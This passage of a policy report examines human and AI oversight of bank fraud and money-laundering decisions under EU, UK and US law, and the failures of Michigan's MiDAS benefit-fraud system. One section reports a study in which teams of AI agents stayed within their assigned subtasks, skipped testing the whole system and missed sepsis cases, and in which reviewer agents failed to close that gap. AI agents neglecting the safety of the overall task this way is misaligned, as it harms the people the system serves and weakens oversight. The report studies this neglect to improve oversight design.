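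*FAA Framework* (2025) reports that between 72 and 83 per cent of the steps in an investigation supported the system's final decision. The rest contributed little or may have pointed the other way. This bears on anchoring because a reviewer most needs to see those remaining steps, but a fluent summary written to justify the decision is likely to leave them out.

A study in a related field is more encouraging. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) tested 14 analysts at two Chinese provincial securities bureaus as they looked for companies that exaggerate their use of AI. Those who received AI-written evidence reports detected 28.3 percentage points more of the false claims and worked 43.1 per cent faster, with no significant rise in false accusations. Analysts found it most useful that the reports showed the evidence for each claim instead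 of giving one verdict on the whole document. A bank could likewise show the evidence for and against each suspicion separately.

The numbers should be treated with some caution, however. According to the study, the analysts were assigned to two groups, and 92.9 per cent of those with the reports found them useful. That is 13 out of 14, which is impossible if some of the 14 analysts were in the other group, so either the analysts switched groups or the description is wrong. With so few people, the lack of a significant rise in false accusations is also weak evidence that there was no rise.

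### When a person makes the software worse

A bank deciding whether to keep a reviewer needs to know whether the person and the software do better together than the software does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that allowed such comparisons. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The gap was statistically significant but fairly small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses came in tasks where people made decisions, and results were better in tasks where they created something, such as a text.

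Adding an AI tended to help when people outperformed it, but when the AI outperformed them, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, highlights an experiment on spotting fake reviews in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time. Seeing its advice raised people's accuracy from 55 to 69 per cent, but they also rejected some correct advice.

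These results apply only partly to financial crime. Checking an alert is a decision task, the kind in which the experiments found losses. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and AI has improved a lot since then. If the pattern holds, people now perform worse than AI in more tasks, and their overrides do more harm. But the average result is weak evidence about a bank that sends its analysts only the doubtful cases.

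Investigators can also do things that a laboratory task leaves out, such as phoning the caterer to ask for an invoice, which may settle the matter. Reviewers compare least favourably with the software when they see the same information it does and have a minute to decide whether they disagree with it.

### Advice that discriminates

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Germany and Italy. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose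 well.

About a third of the participants had no AI. Another third had a "fair" one that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned the last group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair AI and the discriminatory AI to the same small extent. When the AI clearly recommended one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The discriminatory AI still influenced the outcome. Participants without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men.

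So a reviewer who distrusts the software can still pass on its bias, because following advice only slightly more often than chance skews the results if the advice always leans the same way. The participants' own preferences also affected their choices by about the same amount with or without an AI, and the fair AI did not remove their bias over nationality.

Half the participants came from banking, but they were choosing borrowers in a game for a few euros, not deciding whether to report a customer. The software's advice was probably also better than it would be in practice, because the researchers trained it on the same pool of applicants. The result is still relevant to money laundering cases, where files show names, nationalities and countries of payment. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked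 for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends monitoring the outcomes of such decisions and giving staff data on their performance and possible biases.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan draws a more radical conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Green argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable without fixing them. An agency that would hesitate to let an unreliable program accuse people of fraud may go ahead once it can promise that an official will check each case.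 The agency and its supplier can then also blame the official, a problem discussed in a later section.

Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the kind of human review it plans. The public could then examine and approve the agency's case through a democratic process.

The first step of the argument is better supported than the second, because experiments like those above can show that reviewers miss errors, but it is much harder to show that an agency would have abandoned a system if it could not have promised human review. Staff took part in some of Michigan's wrongful findings of benefit fraud, which a later section covers, so a person's involvement does not guarantee a correct decision.

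A poor reviewer may still be better than none. With the costs from the earlier example and the real analysts' error rates, approving a payment that has a 15 per cent chance of being fraudulent costs $1,500 on average, and blocking it costs $1,700. Sending it to an analyst who misses half of all frauds costs about $1,010. Green's evidence does not show that human reviewers are useless, and a rule that removed them could make matters worse. Bank of America's customers suffered after the bank stopped investigating their claims, not because investigators were approving a filter's decisions without checking them.

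This reply works only where someone has measured how well the reviewers catch errors, and Green could fairly answer that hardly anyone measures this. It also doesn't settle whether the agency should have bought the system at all, because a reviewer who corrects half the errors of a very bad program still leaves the other half.

Other writers accept the evidence but want to repair oversight. Johann Laux of Oxford, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and proposes building distrust of them into the institution, for example through collective decisions and limited terms of office. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine objects that the AI Act assumes systems are designed to make oversight effective, and calls for mandatory tests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight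 Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that a checklist test is cheap but can pass a reviewer who catches nothing, while an experiment with real reviewers is slow and expensive, and its result may not hold in another setting.

Green's remedy would need some changes to work for a bank, because banks are private and publishing the details of a detection system would help criminals evade it. But a supervisor could examine the evidence in confidence and ask the bank what share of planted errors its reviewers catch. That figure would be far more informative than a statement that a person reviews every case.

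### Designs for better review

A bank can make its analysts judge a case before they see the machine's output. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, including one in which they answered first. The designs reduced overreliance on the AI compared with explaining its advice, but people disliked the most effective ones. The task was choosing ingredients for meals, so the size of the effect may be different for bank analysts.

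The analyst should still see the score afterwards. In the 2022 fraud experiment, analysts refused 19 per cent of lawful purchases without the score and 12 per cent with it. A bank that recorded analysts' answers before and after they saw the score could also find out whether they correct wrong answers more often than they abandon right ones. The method is too slow for a ten-second payment, but it suits the decision to report or to keep an account frozen. It also keeps analysts in practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) suggests that a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may lose the judgement that came from drafting them. The article relies on examples rather than measurements, but an investigator who only edits drafts could plausibly lose skills in the same way.

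Planted test cases directly measure how well analysts catch mistakes. Airports already use them, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A bank could add solved cases to the queue, some with a wrong score or a mistaken draft attached. The tests should include innocent customers flagged by the software, or analysts will learn to pass by suspecting everyone.

Small tests give imprecise estimates of how well an analyst catches crime. An analyst who catches 16 of 20 planted cases of crime scores 80 per cent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. If the analyst catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71 and 87 per cent. Planted cases are therefore better for assessing a team than for ranking its members. They also make crime more common in the queue, which may keep analysts more alert. The bank must remove planted cases before anyone reports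 them to the authorities.

Asking for a written reason is cheaper, but if analysts have to explain themselves only when they disagree with the software, agreeing becomes the quicker choice. The bank should ask for a reason either way, at least in a random sample of cases. A useful reason names a fact that supports the decision and the strongest fact against it. "Consistent with customer profile" would fit almost any file, and a language model can quickly produce a more polished version. Writing a reason may also make analysts more confident without making them more accurate, as explanations did. The clearest benefit of a written reason is that someone else can later examine why an analyst overrode the software or agreed with it.

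Giving each person fewer cases addresses a more basic problem, lack of time. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports that Green told the *Financial Times* that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule". An analyst with seven hours can spend about two minutes on each of 200 alerts, or more than eight minutes on each of 50.

But unless the bank can hire more people, software will then have to close the other 150 alerts. Suppose a two-minute review catches half of the criminals in the alerts reviewed and an eight-minute review catches 80 per cent. Spending eight minutes on each of 50 alerts catches more criminals than spending two minutes on each of all 200 only if those 50 contain more than five-eighths of the criminals in the queue. Reducing the caseload therefore helps most when the bank already has scores that rank alerts well, or when it can stop weak rules from producing so many alerts.

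### A second AI as the checker

An AI checker does not get tired, and a bank can run one on every case, but it may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. If one system misses 20 per cent of criminals and an independent checker catches 80 per cent of those, 4 per cent of all criminals get through. If the checker is the same model reading the same evidence, the figure may stay close to 20 per cent.

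A second review can also add considerable cost and delay while barely improving accuracy. In *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026), a language model reviewed 31 per cent of 12,439 cases that other software had analysed for malicious programs. Average costs roughly doubled, and the slowest 5 per cent of decisions took almost 23 seconds or more, up from about 0.2 seconds. A standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1 rose by only 0.004.

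*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of AI agents checking one another. The researchers asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice. In the team, a manager agent gave each of the other eight a part of the work.

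With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and small for the remaining two. Srinivasan and colleagues then required reviewers to approve each part before the work could proceed. They tried separate reviewers, agents reviewing each other's work, and review by the manager. They also told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap.

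Agents in teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Each tended to stay within its own task. These behaviours accounted statistically for 84 per cent of the difference between the single agent and the team. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document stating the safety requirements for the whole system and make one agent responsible for meeting them, with the power to change anyone's work. The same combination did best in a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, although with one model it only partly closed the gap. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference in this second task.

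The study covered only Claude models and no financial task, and its measure of safety would have to be adapted for a bank. A program that treated every patient would have scored perfectly on safety. The document seems to have worked mainly by making the agents more cautious, which in a bank would mean blocking more payments and reporting more customers, including innocent ones. A bank's document would therefore have to limit harm to honest customers as well as the number of missed criminals.

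The finding about responsibility is easier to apply here. In Co-Investigator AI, the checking agent compares the amounts, dates and names in a draft with the records. Like the reviews that failed in the sepsis task, this check covers only one part of the work. A bank could instead make one agent responsible for the whole conclusion and let it reconsider which crime is suspected, request missing evidence or recommend not filing a report. The investigator who signs the report needs the same powers and enough time to use them.

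## What the law counts as a human decision

In Europe, a decision signed by an investigator may still legally count as automated if the investigator lacked the power or time to disagree. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a bank cannot avoid the restriction by having someone approve the software's output without reading it. American law has no general equivalent. Police and other public authorities follow partly different rules, which a later section covers.

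### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) split this into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and its effect must be legal or similarly significant. When a bank's software declines one card purchase, the effect is usually too small to qualify because the customer can pay another way. A freeze by the software on the account that receives the customer's wages probably meets all three conditions.

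The lawyer Thomas Helbing notes in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* that even simple if-then rules can fall under Article 22, provided they evaluate the person to some degree. Bank of America's fraud filter, with its three indicators, would probably have qualified if the bank had run it in the EU.

The right sounds like something a customer has to claim, but the CJEU held that it is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A bank therefore needs one of these exceptions before it switches the system on:

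- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the customer.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The customer has explicitly consented.

The consent exception is of little use against crime because a launderer can refuse to consent. The contract exception works better when speed is essential. A bank with ten seconds to complete an instant transfer can argue that it could not perform the contract without automated checks. That argument is much weaker when an account stays frozen for three weeks, because someone has ample time to read the file.

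Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as a purpose for which automated decisions should be allowed when "expressly authorised" by EU or national law. The recital has no binding force of its own, so a bank still has to identify a law that permits the decision and protects the customer. A statute that only requires banks to monitor payments does not obviously permit them to freeze accounts without human involvement.

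Even under an exception, the customer must be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a person to intervene. Article 22 expressly requires this only for the contract and consent exceptions, but the CJEU applied the same minimum to laws that authorise automated decisions. These rights begin after the decision, and they help only customers who use them. Article 22 can therefore allow a human-out-of-the-loop design with a human appeal. A bank that wants to stay outside Article 22 needs a person to take a meaningful part in the decision before it takes effect.

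Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as religion, health or union membership, which ordinary payments can easily reveal.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority applied Article 22 to suspected fraud, in a case against Uber. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator CNIL, reports a fine of €824,990,000. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud, and the Dutch authority found no human intervention at all. Low customer ratings could also lead to deactivation. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* dates the events to between 2018 and 2022 and reports that Uber has stopped the practice but appealed against the fine.

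When a bank freezes wages on suspicion of fraud, Article 22 may therefore apply even if the freeze is temporary. The bank's position is somewhat better than Uber's, because financial crime law obliges it to act on some suspicions. Article 22 may also change. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* mentions a pending EU proposal to restructure it, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that the proposed GDPR changes still had to go through the legislative process.

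### When the score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after the German credit bureau involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court called OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and delete anything incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the weighting secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

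The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low SCHUFA score led to refusal in almost all cases. Otherwise, a refused applicant could be left with no way to get an explanation, because the lender generally doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score and the bureau would have no duty to explain it. Because the result depends on how much weight the lender gives the score, an employee's signature on the refusal would probably not have taken SCHUFA outside Article 22.

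The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning fits some of the fraud and money-laundering scores that banks buy, depending largely on the vendor's role. If the vendor only runs software on the bank's data and follows the bank's instructions, the bank is responsible for both the score and the decision. A vendor that pools data from many banks and sells each of them a score for the same person looks much more like SCHUFA.

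How the bank uses the score matters just as much. In the three-route system described earlier, software acts alone on cases above the upper cut-off, so the score determines the outcome for those customers. An analyst reviews cases in the middle band and may look at other evidence. The same vendor's score could therefore be a decision about one customer and only evidence about another.

A vendor covered by the ruling would have trouble qualifying for an exception. It usually has no contract with the bank's customers and has not asked for their consent. Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", which might let the vendor rely on the customer's contract with the bank, but that reading is uncertain. Otherwise the vendor needs a law that authorises its scoring.

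The CJEU set no numerical threshold for when a decision draws "strongly" on a score, and the refusal rate alone would mislead. Suppose a bank refuses 96 per cent of the applicants a vendor scores as high-risk. Its analysts may be following the score blindly, or the score may be so accurate that careful analysts would refuse nearly all of the same people without seeing it. Having analysts judge cases before they see the score, as described earlier, would show which explanation is right.

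The vendor's secrecy is also a weaker defence than it was. In a 2025 case about the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If the firm claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the person's rights. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000* (2025) discusses a regulator's fine on a financial company that automatically refused credit card applications and then failed to explain the refusals properly.

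### Article 76(5), from July 2027

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, has its own rule on automated decisions. Article 76(5), reproduced in Springlex's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), lets banks and other firms with anti-money-laundering duties adopt decisions produced by automated processes or AI, on three conditions.

The first condition limits the system to data that the firm obtained under Chapter III of the regulation, which covers customer due diligence, the checks a bank makes on who its customers are and how they use their accounts. A customer's transactions should qualify because monitoring them is part of due diligence, but a profile bought from an advertising broker should not. A vendor's score based on other banks' customers is a doubtful case. A literal reading might even exclude the bank's own earlier reports on the customer,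 since a different chapter governs reporting. That would be awkward for the many banks that treat an earlier report as a reason for closer scrutiny.

The second condition in Article 76(5) lists decisions that need "meaningful human intervention" to make sure they are accurate and appropriate. The list is short, and it leaves out much of what financial crime software does:

| Decision | Does Article 76(5) require human intervention? |
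|---|---|
| Opening an account or refusing to | Yes |
| Keeping a customer or closing the account | Yes |
| Carrying out or refusing a one-off transaction for someone who is not a regular customer | Yes |
| Increasing or reducing the due diligence on a customer | Yes |
| Raising an alert, or not raising one | Not named |
| Closing an alert | Not named |
| Sending a suspicious activity report | Not named |
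| Blocking an existing customer's payment | Not named |
| Freezing an account | Not named |

The listed decisions include favourable ones, so an app that opens an account within minutes, with no employee involved, would seem to need a person as much as one that refuses an applicant. Software that moves a customer from standard to enhanced checks because a risk score has risen would seem to need one too, which could add a lot of routine work. The article does not specify whether the person must intervene before the decision takes effect. The safer reading is that they must, because a later review could hardly ensure that a refusal was accurate when the bank made it.

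Of the decisions omitted from the list, a freeze is the hardest to interpret. A bank that freezes an account for a day still maintains the relationship, but after three months the customer might reasonably call it a closure. Article 22 of the GDPR applies either way. The bank could argue that Article 76(5) is the law authorising its automatic freeze, but the CJEU requires such a law to give customers at least a right to human intervention. For decisions outside the list, Article 76(5) provides only the third condition, that the customer may obtain an explanation and challenge the decision. A bank that freezes accounts automatically would be wise to offer human review on request as well.

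The third condition has an exception for suspicious activity reports, because a bank that explained a report would be tipping off the customer. The exception does not extend to related decisions. If the bank reports a customer and then closes the account, it must explain the closure without revealing the report. It can, for instance, describe unanswered questions about the source of a deposit, but some explanations will inevitably give little detail.

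Article 76(5) requires human involvement only for the decisions it lists. It would not itself stop software from closing alerts and filing reports with no person involved. IAPP's *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, has the heading "Automated processing requires human oversight", which is right for the listed decisions but too broad for others. Banks may still choose to involve a person where Article 76(5) doesn't require it. In NVB's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, the Dutch banking association stresses that analysts currently decide whether to file a report.

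The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority could still clarify what it expects. CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* reports that the authority published draft guidelines for consultation on 3 June 2026. The guidelines cover the monitoring that produces alerts, so they would be a natural place to address the automatic closure of those alerts.

### The AI Act's exception for fraud detection

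The EU's AI Act puts its main human oversight duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for systems used to detect financial fraud. Software that looks for money laundering falls outside the list even without this exception, because it does not assess creditworthiness and no other entry appears to cover a bank's monitoring of its own customers. The list also omits software that decides who may open a bank account.

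As a result, an applicant whom software rates as a poor credit risk gets more protection under the AI Act than one whom it flags for possible fraud, although suspicion of fraud is more serious. The exception is partly justified, because fraud systems have to change quickly and openness about them can help criminals. But the Act could have required competent oversight without making banks publish how their systems work. A bank also cannot safely rely on the exception for a fraud model that it also uses to assess creditworthiness.

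The law firm DLA Piper explains that Article 14 requires systems on the list to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision, so a human-on-the-loop design can comply. DLA Piper suggests going further for high-stakes decisions, for example by having two people review them. It also recommends recording and analysing overrides.

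These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. It did not change the list, so the exception for fraud detection remains. A private firm's system already in use by the new date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore install a credit model in November 2027 and run it for years without having to comply with Article 14.

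The Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, starts on 2 August 2026 according to Clyde & Co, and the July amendment did not move that date. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear what a refused borrower can demand under Article 86 before then. Someone refused because of a fraud detection system has to rely on the GDPR even after December 2027.

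### Britain's move from prohibition to permission

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. For most automated decisions, a British bank no longer has to meet one of the three exceptions in the old Article 22. It must instead tell customers about significant automated decisions, let them respond, give them access to a person and let them contest the outcome. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes this as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

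Two restrictions remain. The first limits decisions based on sensitive data. The second, which particularly affects financial crime work, prevents firms from basing automated decisions on a "recognised legitimate interest", a pre-approved purpose that exempts them from weighing the effect on the people concerned. Preventing crime is one such purpose, so a bank can rely on it to analyse a customer's data but needs different grounds for letting software freeze the account. If it chooses ordinary legitimate interests, it has to weigh the harm to the customer.

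The UK reform also put a test into the statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator expects the person involved to:

- review the decision at a point where they can still affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
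- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this every time, and before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count, and neither do occasional spot checks, because the decisions nobody checks remain solely automated. A bank can therefore use the random checks Deng proposes to find out how often its software is wrong, but they do not make the unchecked decisions human ones.

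The ICO uses an account freeze for suspected fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant. If a firm cannot reliably tell which customers a decision will seriously affect, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to all of them. A bank rarely knows whether a blocked payment was for a restaurant bill or a rent deposit, so this advice could extend the safeguards to many smaller blocks.

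The guidance is less clear about simple rules. If a shop's managers decide which payment cards to accept, the ICO regards the software that enforces their choice as applying a human decision. A bank might argue the same about a rule that flags several cash deposits just under a reporting limit. But that rule evaluates a particular customer's behaviour, which a list of accepted cards does not.

All of this guidance is provisional, and the courts may read the statute differently. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the previous version will stay available until the regulator finishes the new one, which will also feed into a statutory code of practice. On 13 November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A draft impact assessment from the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that firms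 implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so clearer guidance would help.

### The United States

American federal law gives bank customers no general right to have a person make or review a decision about them. Their rights depend on the kind of decision. Customers who dispute an electronic payment can rely on the bank's duty to investigate errors, described earlier. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives someone refused credit a right to the main reasons, but a lender can comply by using software that generates accurate reasons.

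The Fair Credit Reporting Act matters more to people who cannot open an account. Many American banks check applicants against databases of past account problems, including suspected fraud. If a bank refuses someone because of such a report, it must tell them so and name the company that supplied the report. The applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors, which the company generally has 30 days to investigate. The applicant has no right to make the bank reconsider, even if the data is corrected.

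State law adds little for most bank customers. Transcend's *Automated decision-making*, a software company's glossary, mentions Californians' rights to opt out of profiling, but California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the main federal financial privacy law. That exemption covers most of what a bank holds about people with personal accounts.

### Four cases

These hypothetical cases show how much the answer depends on the country and on what the software decides:

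| Case | EU before July 2027 | EU from July 2027 | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses an account | Needs an exception and a human appeal | A person must intervene if the refusal is on laundering grounds | Allowed with a human appeal | No general right to a person |
| Software closes an alert | No right to a person | Not on the list | No right to a person | No right to a person |
| A reviewer approves 99 per cent of recommendations | Depends on the quality of review | Depends on the quality of review | Depends on the quality of review | No general test |
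| A bank follows a vendor's score | The score may itself be the decision | The limit on data may also exclude the score | Depends mainly on the bank's own review | The applicant may be able to dispute the data |

A nurse applies online for a bank account, and software rejects her because her address appears in an old money laundering case. Today a bank in the EU would probably argue that automated screening is necessary before it can enter into a contract with her. She could then ask for a person to review the decision, and might show that she moved in after the suspect left. From July 2027, a person will have to intervene even if she doesn't ask.

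The result could depend on why the bank refuses her. Article 76 concerns processing to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing, so a bank that refuses her only to protect itself from fraud losses could argue that the GDPR alone applies. Fraudsters often launder their takings through newly opened accounts, so a bank could describe many refusals as preventing either fraud or money laundering. Regulators would have to stop banks from choosing whichever description lets them avoid human review.

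Suppose software dismisses an alert about a customer who is laundering the proceeds of a romance scam. This does not harm the customer, so they have no grounds for complaint under Article 22. The scam victim has good reason to complain, but the software evaluated the launderer rather than the victim, who will probably never learn of the alert. Rules on human decisions protect people from what a bank does to them, but do little for people harmed when it fails to act. In this case, the pressure to check the software comes from the bank's general duty to monitor its customers properly, which a supervisor enforces.

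A reviewer's approval rate cannot settle whether their involvement was meaningful. Suppose that software recommends 1,000 account freezes and a reviewer approves 990. If only ten recommendations were wrong and the reviewer rejected exactly those, the reviewer made no mistakes. If 100 were wrong, the reviewer let the bank freeze the accounts of at least 90 innocent customers. The approval rate is 99 per cent in both cases.

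It can still justify a closer look. According to PPC Land, the Dutch regulator's guidance is that a rubber stamp does not count as human intervention. A reviewer with a minute for each case barely has time to open the customer's records and consider an innocent explanation. Neither the CJEU's judgment nor the ICO's draft sets a minimum review time or override rate. An override quota would be a mistake, since reviewers could meet it by reversing correct decisions. Results from planted cases and records of what the reviewer opened before approving would be much better evidence.

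Suppose a bank refuses every applicant whom a vendor scores above 900 out of 999, and an analyst signs each refusal but sees only the score. In the EU, the vendor's scoring is probably a decision in its own right under the SCHUFA ruling, and the bank's refusal is also open to challenge because the analyst had no way to assess the score. A second signature would not help. The bank would have to give the analyst other evidence, such as the applicant's documents and answers, and let the analyst accept people with high scores when that evidence supports it.

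In the UK, the statutory test is whether a person, here the bank's analyst, was meaningfully involved in taking the decision. British courts may take account of the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, because it came after the UK had left the EU. The ICO expects reviewers to understand the system and consider the data behind its output, so an analyst who sees only a number would probably fail its test. If the vendor won't disclose enough for that, the bank can treat its refusals of applicants as automated decisions and provide the safeguards, but whoever hears an applicant's challenge will still need evidence beyond the score.

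## Benefit fraud systems in Michigan and Britain

A bank can freeze or close the account of a customer it suspects, but a benefit agency can also fine the person it suspects and take the money from their wages or tax refund. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software find fraud, set the penalty and start collecting it. In the autumn of 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped Child Benefit payments to nearly 24,000 claimants, most of whom were entitled to them. HMRC says its staff were involved in every case, while in Michigan often no staff were involved. Both agencies acted against claimants before properly examining the evidence.

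### How MiDAS inferred fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) searched for differences between what claimants had told the agency and what employers reported. It followed fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees, and a federal court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The fullest account of the system comes from that case, *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, which five claimants brought in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

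The agency's calculations created some of the differences. Employers often reported wages for a whole quarter, while claimants reported theirs by the week, so the agency divided the quarter's wages evenly among the weeks. Suppose a welder earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. The agency would assign her $500 for each of the 13 weeks, including the eight when she truthfully reported earning nothing, and the system would treat her as having hidden income.

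MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, which Circuit Judge Clay (2019) quotes from the claimants' complaint in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*. It asked whether claimants had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, with answers such as "I needed the money" and "I did not understand how to report my earnings". It did not say what the agency suspected. Fraud requires intent, which the program had no way to establish, yet certain answers produced a finding of fraud even if the claimant had said that any mistake was unintentional. So did failing to answer within 10 days for people who dealt with the agency online, or 14 days for those who used the post.

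MiDAS usually recorded its findings at night. It then issued a notice about the supposed overpayment, a second notice with the same title and form number that accused the claimant of misleading the agency, and a bill. The bill added a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. One claimant, Khadija Cole, was billed $4,706 for benefits and $18,824 in penalties. People had 30 days to appeal. If they did not, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then intercepted their tax refunds. If that was not enough, the agency took part of their wages.

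Many people missed the deadline because they did not know about it. MiDAS searched up to six years of old claims and posted many of its questions to the online accounts of people who had long since stopped claiming benefits.

CSG, a consultancy that advised the agency, had recommended a human-in-the-loop design in which the software would propose a decision and an examiner would make it. However, the examiner would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree with the software. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalty seemed too harsh, though that hesitation might have protected many claimants.

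### What the 93 per cent measures

The best-known figure about MiDAS is that it was wrong 93 per cent of the time. This comes from a state review of 22,427 findings that the software had made alone, of which reviewers overturned 20,965 and upheld 1,462 (Associated Press, 2017). The figure covers only part of the caseload, as *State review*, a December 2016 report by the radio station Michigan Public, puts the number of cases the system had flagged at 53,633.

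Michigan finished reviewing its fraud determinations the following summer. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for findings made by software alone and those involving an investigator. An earlier release, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives interim results for the findings involving an investigator.

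| Findings reviewed | Number | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Software alone, final result | 40,195 | 85% |
| Staff took part, interim result | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Staff took part, final result | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups, final result | 62,784 | 70% |

The best estimate of the error rate for the software alone is thus 85 per cent. The final group probably includes the cases from the first review. If so, the state overturned about three-quarters of the other cases in the group. In all, it overturned 43,928 findings, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

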